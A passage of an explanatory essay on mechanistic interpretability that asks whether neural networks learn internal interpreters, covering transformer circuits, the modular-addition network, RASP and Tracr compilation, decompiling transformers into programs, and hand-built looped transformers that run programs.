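# Do neural networks learn internal interpreters that run their own programs?

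## What it would mean for a network to contain an interpreter

A neural network is a large arithmetic function whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Researchers have found recognisable algorithms inside some trained networks, but it is less clear what form those algorithms take. A network might have separate machinery for each of its abilities, as a pocket calculator has some wiring for addition and other wiring for square roots. Or training might produce something more like a computer, with one general mechanism that takes in the description of a procedure and carries it out. Programmers call such a mechanism an interpreter. The Python interpreter, for example, is a program that reads another program, written in Python, and executes it instruction by instruction.

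The difference matters to anyone who wants to judge a model by examining its parts. An engineer can work out everything a calculator will ever do from its complete wiring diagram, but what a computer does also depends on its software, which the wiring diagram doesn't show.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and a final matrix converts the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

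*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way suited to reverse-engineering it. Every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers wrote. What a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, so the stream serves as memory as well as a channel between layers. The vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

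Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several heads working in parallel. For a given position, a head computes mixing proportions over the positions it can read from, uses them to average vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the stream vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiply by a second matrix. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, alternates the two kinds through 96 layers.

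The weights are the entries of all these matrices, and they stay the same for every input once training ends. The activations are the vectors that the weights produce from a particular input. Attention blurs this division a little, because a head computes its mixing proportions by comparing vectors in the stream. The proportions are therefore activations too, and they determine which information moves to which token position. Since the input partly determines how the positions connect, there is one reason to think that a transformer could take in instructions as well as data.

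A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. In a well-known example, Wang and colleagues traced the circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, uses to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with the name Mary. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the methods behind such findings by what they can show: whether the network encodes some property, whether a component causes a behaviour, or which algorithm leads from input to output.

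Researchers test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it, and the probe may have worked out the property itself. *Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) addressed the second problem. It trained a language model on short programs, with commands such as "move" and "turn right", alongside their inputs and outputs. The training text never showed the states in between, but a probe could recover them from the activations. A separate intervention indicated that the model, not the probe, represented those states.

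Activation patching tests how a model's internal activations affect its output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and observes the effect on the output. The technique is also called "causal tracing" or "interchange intervention" (*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, 2025). The residual stream is a natural place to patch because everything passed between layers goes through it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) patches the residual stream while models process computer code, to study how they reconcile competing clues about what a program means.

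### One more level in Olah's analogy

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that does this work, compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the readable source code. Chris Olah set out this comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The network's parameters, or weights, correspond to the program binary, its architecture to the processor or virtual machine that runs the binary, and its activations to memory.

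In Olah's analogy, the architecture is already an interpreter, but human engineers designed it and it is the same for every model of its type. The claim at issue here is that the learned weights, which run on the architecture, are themselves a machine that runs a further program. In the same way, the Python interpreter is a binary that runs on a processor and also runs Python programs.

| Ordinary computing | Olah's analogy | What the interpreter claim adds |
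|---|---|---|
| Processor | Architecture | Nothing |
| Binary | Weights | The binary is an interpreter |
| Program that the binary reads | No counterpart | A program representation in the prompt, the activations or part of the weights |
| Memory | Activations | Some of the memory may hold instructions |

A network with a fixed program computes f(x), where x is the input data and the weights always apply the same procedure to x. An interpreter computes I(p, x), where p is a program, x is the data, and the same mechanism I runs many different programs. The program p could be in three places.

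The most obvious source of a program is the prompt. A user might write out a procedure, or give a few worked examples from which the model infers one. When a model picks up a task this way, with no change to its weights, researchers call it in-context learning.

The program could also be a pattern of activations. In a language model, the natural candidate is a task vector, an activation vector that carries a task from one prompt to another. Some researchers design networks to work this way. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), a program is a sequence of vectors, and one shared execution network reads them one at a time, updating an intermediate state at each step.

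Finally, one part of the weights could store p as data while another part reads and executes it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses such a design in a proof. A looped transformer (one that applies the same layers repeatedly) copies an encoded program from its weights into its context, and a fixed machine then decodes and runs it. This case is the hardest to detect because, when p never changes, I(p, x) is just a function of x, and no experiment on inputs and outputs alone could distinguish it from a fixed program. Compiler writers use the same equivalence in partial evaluation, where they fix the program and simplify the interpreter around it to produce a stand-alone program that does the same job. To find an interpreter whose program is stored in the weights, a researcher would have to locate that program and overwrite it.

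### A fixed program: addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out one fixed program almost completely. Their network adds two numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

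The network learned a trigonometric method. The embedding places each number a on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, and sums wrap around at 113 because 113 steps make exactly k full turns. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the coordinates of a and b through the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for sine. The output matrices then compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every candidate answer c, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

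The network does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from the nearest wrong one, which is always one small step away on the circle and has a cosine of about 0.998. A wrong answer that scores almost as high as the correct one at one frequency scores poorly at others, so the sum separates the two.

Few claims about the inside of a network have this much support. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five key frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they deleted everything else from the logits, the loss (the measure of error used in training) fell by 70%, so the discarded part had been making the predictions slightly worse. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

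For about the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network memorised answers. The trigonometric circuit then formed gradually until about epoch 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. Performance improved suddenly only after that, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Other training settings produce other circuits for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes these and proposes an abstract algorithm common to them. The trigonometric method has also been found in a quite different network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) identified it in an image generator that had learned to add using pictures of numbers.

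People can also put fixed programs into weights deliberately, as the compiler Tracr does with programs written in RASP, a small language. Here, training produced a fixed program without anyone specifying it, but the network still computes f(x), where x is the pair (a, b). Its input is two numbers and an equals sign, with no symbol for the operation, so making it multiply instead would require changing the weights.

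### Being a program and running one

The same network is one of the main pieces of evidence for a 2026 hypothesis by Zach Furman that is easy to confuse with the interpreter claim. Furman, who does not claim to have originated the idea, proposes that deep learning works so well because training is a tractable form of program synthesis, meaning a search, biased towards simplicity, for algorithms built from small reusable parts. On this view, a trained network is a program. Furman compares the architecture to a field-programmable chip, a generic grid of logic components, and the learned weights to the configuration that turns the grid into a specific circuit.

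Just as a chip configured as an adder runs no software, the modular-addition network contains no interpreter, even though it fits Furman's hypothesis very well. Evidence that networks learn algorithms is therefore little help in determining whether any of those algorithms is an interpreter. But if the training data come from a great many different procedures, one interpreter may need fewer weights than a separate circuit for each procedure. A search that favours compact solutions would then have some tendency to find the interpreter. That is a reason to look for interpreters, though it doesn't establish what training produces.

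A reader trained in program synthesis objected to Furman's use of that term, which has about sixty years of history. In that field, it covers ways of searching constrained spaces of programs, often with automated logic solvers. Furman had picked "synthesis" to suggest constructing programs rather than enumerating them, but brute-force enumeration is a standard synthesis technique. The reader suggested replacing the term with "Solomonoff induction", an idealised kind of learning that gives more weight to shorter programs. With that change, the reader was mostly surprised that anyone would doubt the thesis.

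### When "interpreter" is an empty word

Any function of two inputs can be written as I(p, x), where p is the program and x is the data. The modular-addition network takes a and b, so we could call a the program "add a" and b the data. The network would then be an interpreter for a language of 113 programs. If that counts, the claim that networks contain interpreters is trivially true.

Four tests give the claim some content:

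- Novelty: the mechanism runs programs that were absent from training.
- Swap: replacing the program representation, and nothing else, changes which function the network computes.
- Composition: two working programs, joined together, make a longer program that also works.
- Steps: the work that the network does grows with the number of steps in the program.

Reading a as a program passes the swap test, because replacing the embedding of 100 with the embedding of 7 makes the network add 7 instead of 100. It does poorly on the other tests. The input has only one slot for a, so a user can't enter "add 100, then add 7" without first adding the two to get 107. Every value of a goes through the same layer in the same single pass. If a number's token never occurred in training, its embedding would contain no information about where the number belongs on the circle.

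In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that meets the tests. It runs programs in MicroPy, a stripped-down relative of Python. The prompt contains the program's definitions and an expression to evaluate. At each step the network either looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or rewrites an expression, for instance by replacing a conditional with whichever branch applies. Training used randomly generated, meaningless programs whose execution traces (the records of their intermediate states) ran to at most 128 lines. The network then ran programs that people had written for binary multiplication and logic puzzles, with traces of up to 7,552 lines, and got every token right. Editing the definitions changes the function the network computes, procedures can call one another, and longer computations take more steps.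 However, the network supplies only the individual steps. The loop that repeats them and the software that clears away finished work are outside its weights.

The swap test needs particular care in ordinary language models, because researchers often do not know which numbers in an activation hold the variable they are after. They therefore fit an alignment map, a function that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, then swap one coordinate and translate back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a form of the triviality objection. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity. The paper's maps scored 100% on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

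The usual remedy, restricting the maps to linear ones, blocks the theorem but leaves a subtler failure. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Someone adds a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female and has no outgoing connections. A linear map can tie that neuron's direction to the direction that controls the verb. Swapping "man" for "woman" through the map then turns "is" into "are", although gender plays no part in how the model picks a verb. Sutter and colleagues found real cases of this in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

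A supposed program representation could be the same kind of artifact. Prompts for different tasks differ in many ways, so a direction that separates them should be easy to find, and a fitted map might combine it with an unrelated direction that affects the output. Copying the whole residual-stream vector avoids the fitted map but may also copy data along with the program. A swap is more convincing when the transplanted program works correctly on new data, and even more so when the other tests support the same conclusion.

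It is hard to establish that a procedure was absent from a training set that covers much of the internet. Counting steps is also difficult, because a transformer with ten layers applies all ten to each token whatever the program is. It can do more work for a longer program only by using more of those layers, looping, or writing out more tokens. An interpreter confined to one pass would run short programs and fail on long ones, and that failure would not prove it was a fixed program.

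### From lookup table to universal machine

Passing the tests and being a computer are both partly matters of degree. In *Computers*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes computers from calculators, hard-wired computers from programmable ones, and special-purpose computers from general-purpose ones. He holds that how a system is classified depends on its mechanism. *There Are Many Kinds of Computing Systems* adds a distinction between machines that store their programs and machines that do not. A scale with fewer distinctions is enough for neural networks.

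The simplest case is a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each question. The modular-addition network was close to a lookup table for its first 1,400 epochs. A fixed program instead computes each answer with a method that also works on new questions.

Machines with a limited instruction set come next. The simplest is a menu, in which part of the input selects one of several fixed programs, as in a network that reads a plus or minus sign and then adds or subtracts. A menu passes the swap test for the programs on it but fails the novelty test for any others. Many impressive results in language models could come from a very long menu. If a network can chain instructions, ten instructions and room for six in a row give it a million possible programs. It needs machinery only for the ten instructions and for stepping through them, whereas a menu would need a separate entry for each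 of the million programs.

The universal machine, at the far end, can carry out any computation given the right program and enough memory and time. MicroPy is a universal language, but the network that Xu and colleagues trained can work with only 4,096 tokens at once. Some networks are universal before any training, so a network's universality may not be a result of its training. Programmability, or how easily a person can get the system to run a desired program, is a separate property and often more useful to know about. A language model that reliably followed new ten-step instructions in plain English, but nothing longer, would fall well short of universality, but anyone reading its circuits would still face the problem of the missing software.

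## Fixed programs: writing them into weights and reading them out

Nanda and colleagues described the modular-addition circuit in formulas specific to that one network. To say in general which fixed programs a transformer can hold, researchers needed a programming language whose operations match what the layers do. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Other groups have since built compilers that turn RASP programs into weights, and in 2026 one group extracted a RASP-like program from trained weights.

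### RASP

Every value in a RASP program is either a sequence as long as the input or a square table of true and false entries, with one row and one column per input position. A program begins with two sequences, `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions counted from 0. If the input is the word "see" and each letter is a token, `tokens` is s, e, e and `indices` is 0, 1, 2. The programmer builds everything else using a few operations.

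| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise operations | Compute a new value at each position from the values already there | Feed-forward layer |
| `select` | Compares every pair of positions and marks each pair true or false | The mixing proportions of an attention head |
| `aggregate` | Averages, for each position, the values at the positions marked true | The averaging that the head then does |
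| `selector_width` | Counts, for each position, how many positions are marked true | Attention followed by a feed-forward layer |

Reversing a word takes two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The first sequence given to `select` supplies a value for each position that a head could read from, called its key. The second supplies a value for each position that receives the result, called its query. For "see" the keys are 0, 1, 2 and the queries are 2, 1, 0. A cell in the table is true where the key equals the query:

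| Receiving position | Reads from 0 (s) | Reads from 1 (e) | Reads from 2 (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | F | **T** |
| 1 | F | **T** | F |
| 2 | **T** | F | F |

`aggregate` then averages the tokens in the true columns of each row. Each row has only one true column, so the output is e, e, s. The program also needs the word's length. RASP computes it by putting a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else, averaging over the whole word to get 1/3, and taking the reciprocal. This computation requires its own attention layer, so reversal needs two.

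To count how often each token occurs, the program compares the tokens with one another:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
counts = selector_width(same)
```

| Receiving position | Reads from 0 (s) | Reads from 1 (e) | Reads from 2 (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (s) | **T** | F | F |
| 1 (e) | F | **T** | **T** |
| 2 (e) | F | **T** | **T** |

The rows contain one, two and two true cells, so the output is 1, 2, 2. An attention head can't count these cells directly, because its mixing proportions always add up to 1, however many positions it reads from. The usual solution puts a marker at the start of the input. The head reads a 1 from the marker and a 0 from each of the w selected positions, so the average is x = 1/(1 + w), and a feed-forward layer recovers w = 1/x − 1. For the second letter of "see", x is 1/3 and w is 2.

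Weiss and colleagues excluded operations from RASP that the transformer architecture can't perform. In RASP, whether one position reads from another can depend only on the values at those two positions. RASP also has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

A RASP program therefore gives an estimate of how large a transformer has to be for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best network scored above 99.5% on seven of them. With one layer instead of two, average accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Sorting, however, still worked 99.0% of the time with one layer fewer. The RASP program sorts by comparing tokens with one another, but the trained network seems to have counted how often each letter of its small alphabet occurred, which is enough to produce the sorted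 list. In the reversal network, the second-layer head matched the `flip` table, but the first-layer head, which should have averaged evenly to find the length, gave more weight to the last position. Training may therefore produce a different method from the one in the RASP program, even in a network of the predicted size.

### Tracr: from a program to weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs and where each operation goes, but not the numbers in the matrices. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that supplies them. They wanted networks whose mechanism is known in advance, so that researchers could check whether interpretability tools find it. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

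```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx" it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first builds a graph with a node for each operation, then lists every value each node could produce. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and maximum input length beforehand.

Each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream. A categorical variable, such as a token, is stored as a one-hot vector, which has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable takes up a single dimension. The subspaces are at right angles, so writing to one variable never changes another. The example has a 14-dimensional stream, with 12 dimensions for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

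Tracr turns element-wise operations (maps) into feed-forward layers. For categorical variables, the layer is a lookup table. For numerical variables, the first matrix and the neurons identify which narrow interval the input falls in, and the second matrix assigns an output to that interval.

Tracr turns selectors into attention heads. One matrix gives a score of 1 to every selected pair of positions and 0 to every other pair. The softmax function then converts these scores into the proportions in which the head mixes values from different positions. With a score difference of 1, a selected position would count only about 2.7 times as much as an unselected one, so Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, which reduces the share of unselected positions to almost nothing. Tracr can also give the beginning-of-sequence marker a score of 1/2, so that the head reads from it only when no other position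 is selected. A second matrix carries the averaged values from the input variable's subspace to the output variable's subspace.

The compiler then assigns these blocks to layers. An operation must come after everything it depends on, so Tracr places each node according to the longest chain of operations leading to it, and merges blocks that can run in parallel. In the example, a feed-forward layer has to compute `is_x` before an attention head can average it. Since the architecture alternates the two types and starts with attention, the compiled network has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. Finally, Tracr writes out the matrices in standard transformer form, but without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most trained transformers include.

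Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that compiled networks are far from trained ones. RASP's attention is all or nothing and its output is a definite answer, whereas circuits in language models often raise or lower the probabilities of certain tokens. Keeping a separate subspace for every variable through all the layers is wasteful, and real networks probably reuse dimensions. Tracr also doesn't support selectors joined by "and" or "or", and they prove that the natural construction for "or" can't work in general. They doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way, and they advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool.

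They also tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by training one matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The 14-dimensional example worked about as well with 6 dimensions. A sorting program stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original network. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The original network stored each token's destination as a one-hot vector, but the compressed one seems to store it as a single number. Even this limited training made the source code an inaccurate description of the network.

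### One program per set of weights

A compiler translates a program once, in advance, while an interpreter has to be present when the program runs. Tracr's networks, like the modular-addition network, contain no interpreter. To make the example count the letter a instead of x, someone has to change the source code and compile new weights. RASP and Tracr therefore show in detail what fixed programs look like, but they provide no evidence that networks contain interpreters.

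A fixed program can treat part of its input as a rule, so the boundary between fixed programs and interpreters is not perfectly sharp. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that takes statements such as "b is in B" and "everything in B is in F" and determines whether b is in F. Replacing the rule changes the answer. But the program handles only statements of this type, and the number of layers limits how many it can chain together. Some hand-built transformers read whole programs from their input, which requires a way to repeat a step.

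ALTA, a language and compiler that Peter Shaw and colleagues published in 2024, adds loops to this approach. It compiles programs to a Universal Transformer, a type of looped transformer, so a program can step through an input of any length. One ALTA program computes parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s) by going through the string and updating a running answer. Repetition alone does not make the network an interpreter, because the program is still part of the weights, and computing something other than parity requires compiling another program.

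### Which programs training finds

Compilers show what weights can hold, but training may produce something quite different. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used RASP to predict what training produces. They looked at length generalisation, in which a network trains on short inputs and is then tested on longer ones. This test should distinguish an algorithm that works at every length from a shortcut that works only on short inputs.

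Full RASP includes many programs that training is unlikely to find, so Zhou and colleagues defined a restricted version called RASP-L, for "learnable". Its variables are small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that position embeddings that supported such arithmetic for inputs of 20 tokens would probably not support it for inputs of 50.

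Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- Realizability: a single transformer can compute the correct next token at every input length.
- Simplicity: a short RASP-L program can do so.
- Diversity: the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fit them but fail on longer inputs.

This is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. The idea resembles the preference for compact algorithms in Furman's hypothesis, but uses a measure of length designed for transformers.

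Zhou and colleagues wrote short RASP-L programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, copying a sequence without repeated tokens, and sorting. They could not write short programs for addition, parity, or copying a sequence with repeated tokens. Networks trained from scratch generalized to longer inputs on the first group of tasks but not on the second. After training on counts of up to 50 numbers, a network was almost perfect on counts of 100. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once the inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

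Seven tasks are not many, and "no short program exists" partly means that the researchers didn't find one. Stronger evidence comes from changing a task so that a short program can solve it. Parity takes as many steps as there are bits, which is too many for a fixed stack of layers. When the network wrote down the running answer as it went, each new token required only one step, and most networks trained on lengths above 35 were then perfect at length 50. Addition becomes simpler if the network writes the last digit first, because it can work out each carry from the digit it has just written. With labels marking the digit positions, backwards addition generalised even to sums where the carry ran through the whole number. Addition in the usual order did so only when the researchers trained the network on a wider range of carry lengths, as the diversity condition would suggest. But writing out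 the steps made performance worse in the most-frequent-token task, where it required a more complicated program than giving the answer alone.

The conjecture, which Zhou and colleagues call "phenomenological", is about how networks behave. They do not claim that a trained network's weights resemble a compiled RASP-L program. A network could generalise well by some other means, so the next step was to examine the internals of trained networks.

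### From weights back to code

One approach is to limit the network, before training, to certain kinds of programs. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs, which *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes as discrete transformers constrained to implement programs that people can read. These transformers' variables and attention patterns take definite values instead of blends, so a person can convert the trained network into ordinary code. However, networks restricted this way may learn different algorithms from standard transformers.

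Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from normally trained transformers. This decompilation, from weights to source code, is the reverse of what Tracr does.

They start by rewriting the whole network as a program in a RASP dialect. Let t be the one-hot vector for the token at a position and p the one-hot vector for the position itself. The residual stream at position i begins as Et_i + Pp_i, where E and P are the embedding matrices. An attention head scores position j by multiplying the streams at i and j with a matrix M, which comes from the head's weights. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

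(Et_i + Pp_i)ᵀM(Et_j + Pp_j) = t_iᵀ(EᵀME)t_j + t_iᵀ(EᵀMP)p_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀME)t_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀMP)p_j

Each term is a `select` operation between two variables with clear meanings. The matrix EᵀME, for instance, has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entries give how strongly each token attends to each other token. The same procedure works for the later layers. If a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, the resulting program computes exactly what the network does.

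The program's size is a problem. In a network with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, and each head has to compare every pair of them. By the fourth layer there are 2,000 variables, and a four-layer network becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

In the second step, the researchers cut this down by attaching an adjustable gate to each connection and training the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original. A constant replaces the value each closed connection carried, so the remaining lines are those whose values affect the output. Where they can, the researchers also replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations such as "key equals query". They count the decompilation as a success if the program makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a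 match only if the two agree at every position where the network was trained to make a prediction.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to small GPT-2-style models with one, two or four layers. Training inputs were up to 50 tokens long and test inputs up to 150. The tasks comprised 11 algorithmic tasks, similar to those of Zhou and colleagues, and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings of properly nested brackets). The table shows how many tasks yielded a program, split by whether any network for the task generalised to longer inputs.

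| | Tasks with a network that generalised | Tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The 16-million-line program came from a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which average all the tokens, use each letter's share as its score, and predict the letter with the highest score. A one-layer network for the same task produced a 56-line program, which pruning reduced to three lines equivalent to these.

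The program for copying a sequence with no repeated tokens has two attention steps. The first records the preceding token at each position. The second finds the earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token, and outputs the token there. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, and Zhou and colleagues had used it in their RASP-L program for the task.

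A network that checked brackets nested up to four deep learned a version of the marker trick in `selector_width`. Averaging gives it the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the beginning-of-sequence marker, rather than their counts. The marker appears exactly once, so its share equals that of a single bracket. The network allows another opening bracket as long as the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share.

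The link between generalising and decompiling also appears among networks trained on the same task. A one-layer network trained to count scored 0% on the longest inputs and could not be decompiled, but a two-layer network scored 99.3% and could. In one training run on copying, the network scored 99.9% on short inputs after 1,400 steps but only 81.0% on the longest ones, and no program could be extracted from it. By the end of training, it scored 99.2% on the longest inputs and could be decompiled.

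The networks that could not be decompiled may have had a simple program for short inputs, hidden by their erratic behaviour on long ones. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond length 100, and required the program to match them only up to length 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled. The other three evidently do their tasks almost perfectly, at the lengths they were trained on, by a method that this technique can't reduce to a short program.

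The networks that generalised weren't always the ones that could be decompiled. The researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights. On one of the copying tasks, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On a task with three interleaved sequences, two could be decompiled although none had generalised. Layer normalisation was the obstacle to decompiling on five of the formal languages, because the networks needed it in its original form. The ten networks for the most-frequent-letter task all yielded the same program, even though the connections left after pruning formed seven different graphs, so different circuits for one task don't always implement different algorithms.

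This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce compact fixed programs. It is not much evidence about interpreters, because each network learned a single task and didn't need one. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program because its training data are so varied, though it may contain sub-programs for particular tasks. If a model did contain an interpreter, successful decompilation would recover the interpreter's own code. Any program the model read from its prompt would appear only in the values of that code's variables during a particular run.

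### When a reading of a network is true

A program can match a network's outputs without being the program the network runs, as the compressed Tracr sorter showed. Most researchers therefore also check the intermediate steps, by swapping internal variables through an alignment map. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that this check establishes little when the map can be arbitrarily complex.

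For the theorem to apply, the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and, for each possible output, have some activation that would lead to it. The network must also solve the task and be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order. The requirement that layers preserve the input explains much of the result, because if a layer still contains the entire input, a complicated enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from it, whether or not the network ever computes that variable.

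Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of vectors and compute (a = b) = (c = d), which is true if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. They then tested whether the network computes the two inner equalities separately. With linear maps, the evidence for this weakened sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network had moved on to a later step. But non-linear maps gave a nearly perfect fit in every layer, so a conclusion about where a variable is located can depend on the kind of map used.

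Sutter and colleagues also examined language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. Their non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for the task even with the two smallest models, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect match throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Simpler maps did well only later in training, and linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's performance. So how simple a map can be and still work does seem informative, but they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. They also point out that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

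Decompilation is less prone to this problem because its variables start as tokens and positions and its matrices are products of the network's own weights, which leaves no free choice of map at the beginning. Simplification does involve some fitting, since training adjusts the gates and refits some of the feed-forward functions. It is reassuring that the method found no short program for the networks that didn't generalise, because a method flexible enough to fit one to any network would have done so for those too.

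Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the narrower question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.

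If networks A and B use different algorithms, a variant of A should be more similar to A than to B. If they use the same algorithm, the variant should be about equally likely to be closer to either. Each trial makes this comparison once for a variant of A and once for a variant of B. If s is the number of times in n trials that a variant is closer to its parent, the network it was made from, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. The score is 0 when variants are always closer to their parents (s = 2n) and 1 when that happens half the time (s = n).

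Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on networks whose algorithms they had written in RASP. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four of their programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They used 100 variants of each program. The score was high between networks running the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

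They then studied indirect object identification, where earlier work had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another. Similarity scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

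The score can also compare two tasks within one model. In GPT-2, predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation was more similar to identifying parts of speech than predicting tokens in general was. An interpreter would use one mechanism for many tasks, but fixed programs that share a few components would look similar on this measure. The method also needs a circuit for each task to make the variants. Because it compares activations only up to a linear transformation, it depends on the same assumption about how networks store information that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

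## Interpreters built by hand out of attention layers

Tracr compiles a program into a network's weights, but a network that takes its program from the input needs the parts of a processor: somewhere to keep the instructions, and ways to find the next instruction, fetch the data it refers to, and repeat the cycle. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) worked out weights for each of these parts by hand and assembled them into a looped transformer that runs programs.

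### Memory, pointers and a program counter

The machine's input is a grid of numbers with one column for each token position. Some columns contain the program, one instruction per column. Others are memory, one value per column. The rest are a scratchpad, where the network puts the instruction and values it is working on, along with the program counter, which gives the position of the next instruction. Each pass through the layers produces a new grid of the same size, which becomes the input to the next pass, so anything the network writes to memory on one pass is available on the next.

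Each column also carries a label, which is its position written in binary with −1 in place of 0. In a grid of eight columns, the label of column 5 (101 in binary) is (+1, −1, +1). Multiplying two labels entry by entry and adding up the products gives 3 if the labels are the same. Each bit that differs lowers the total by 2, so two different labels give at most 1. An instruction that refers to column 5 contains a copy of that column's label, which serves as a pointer.

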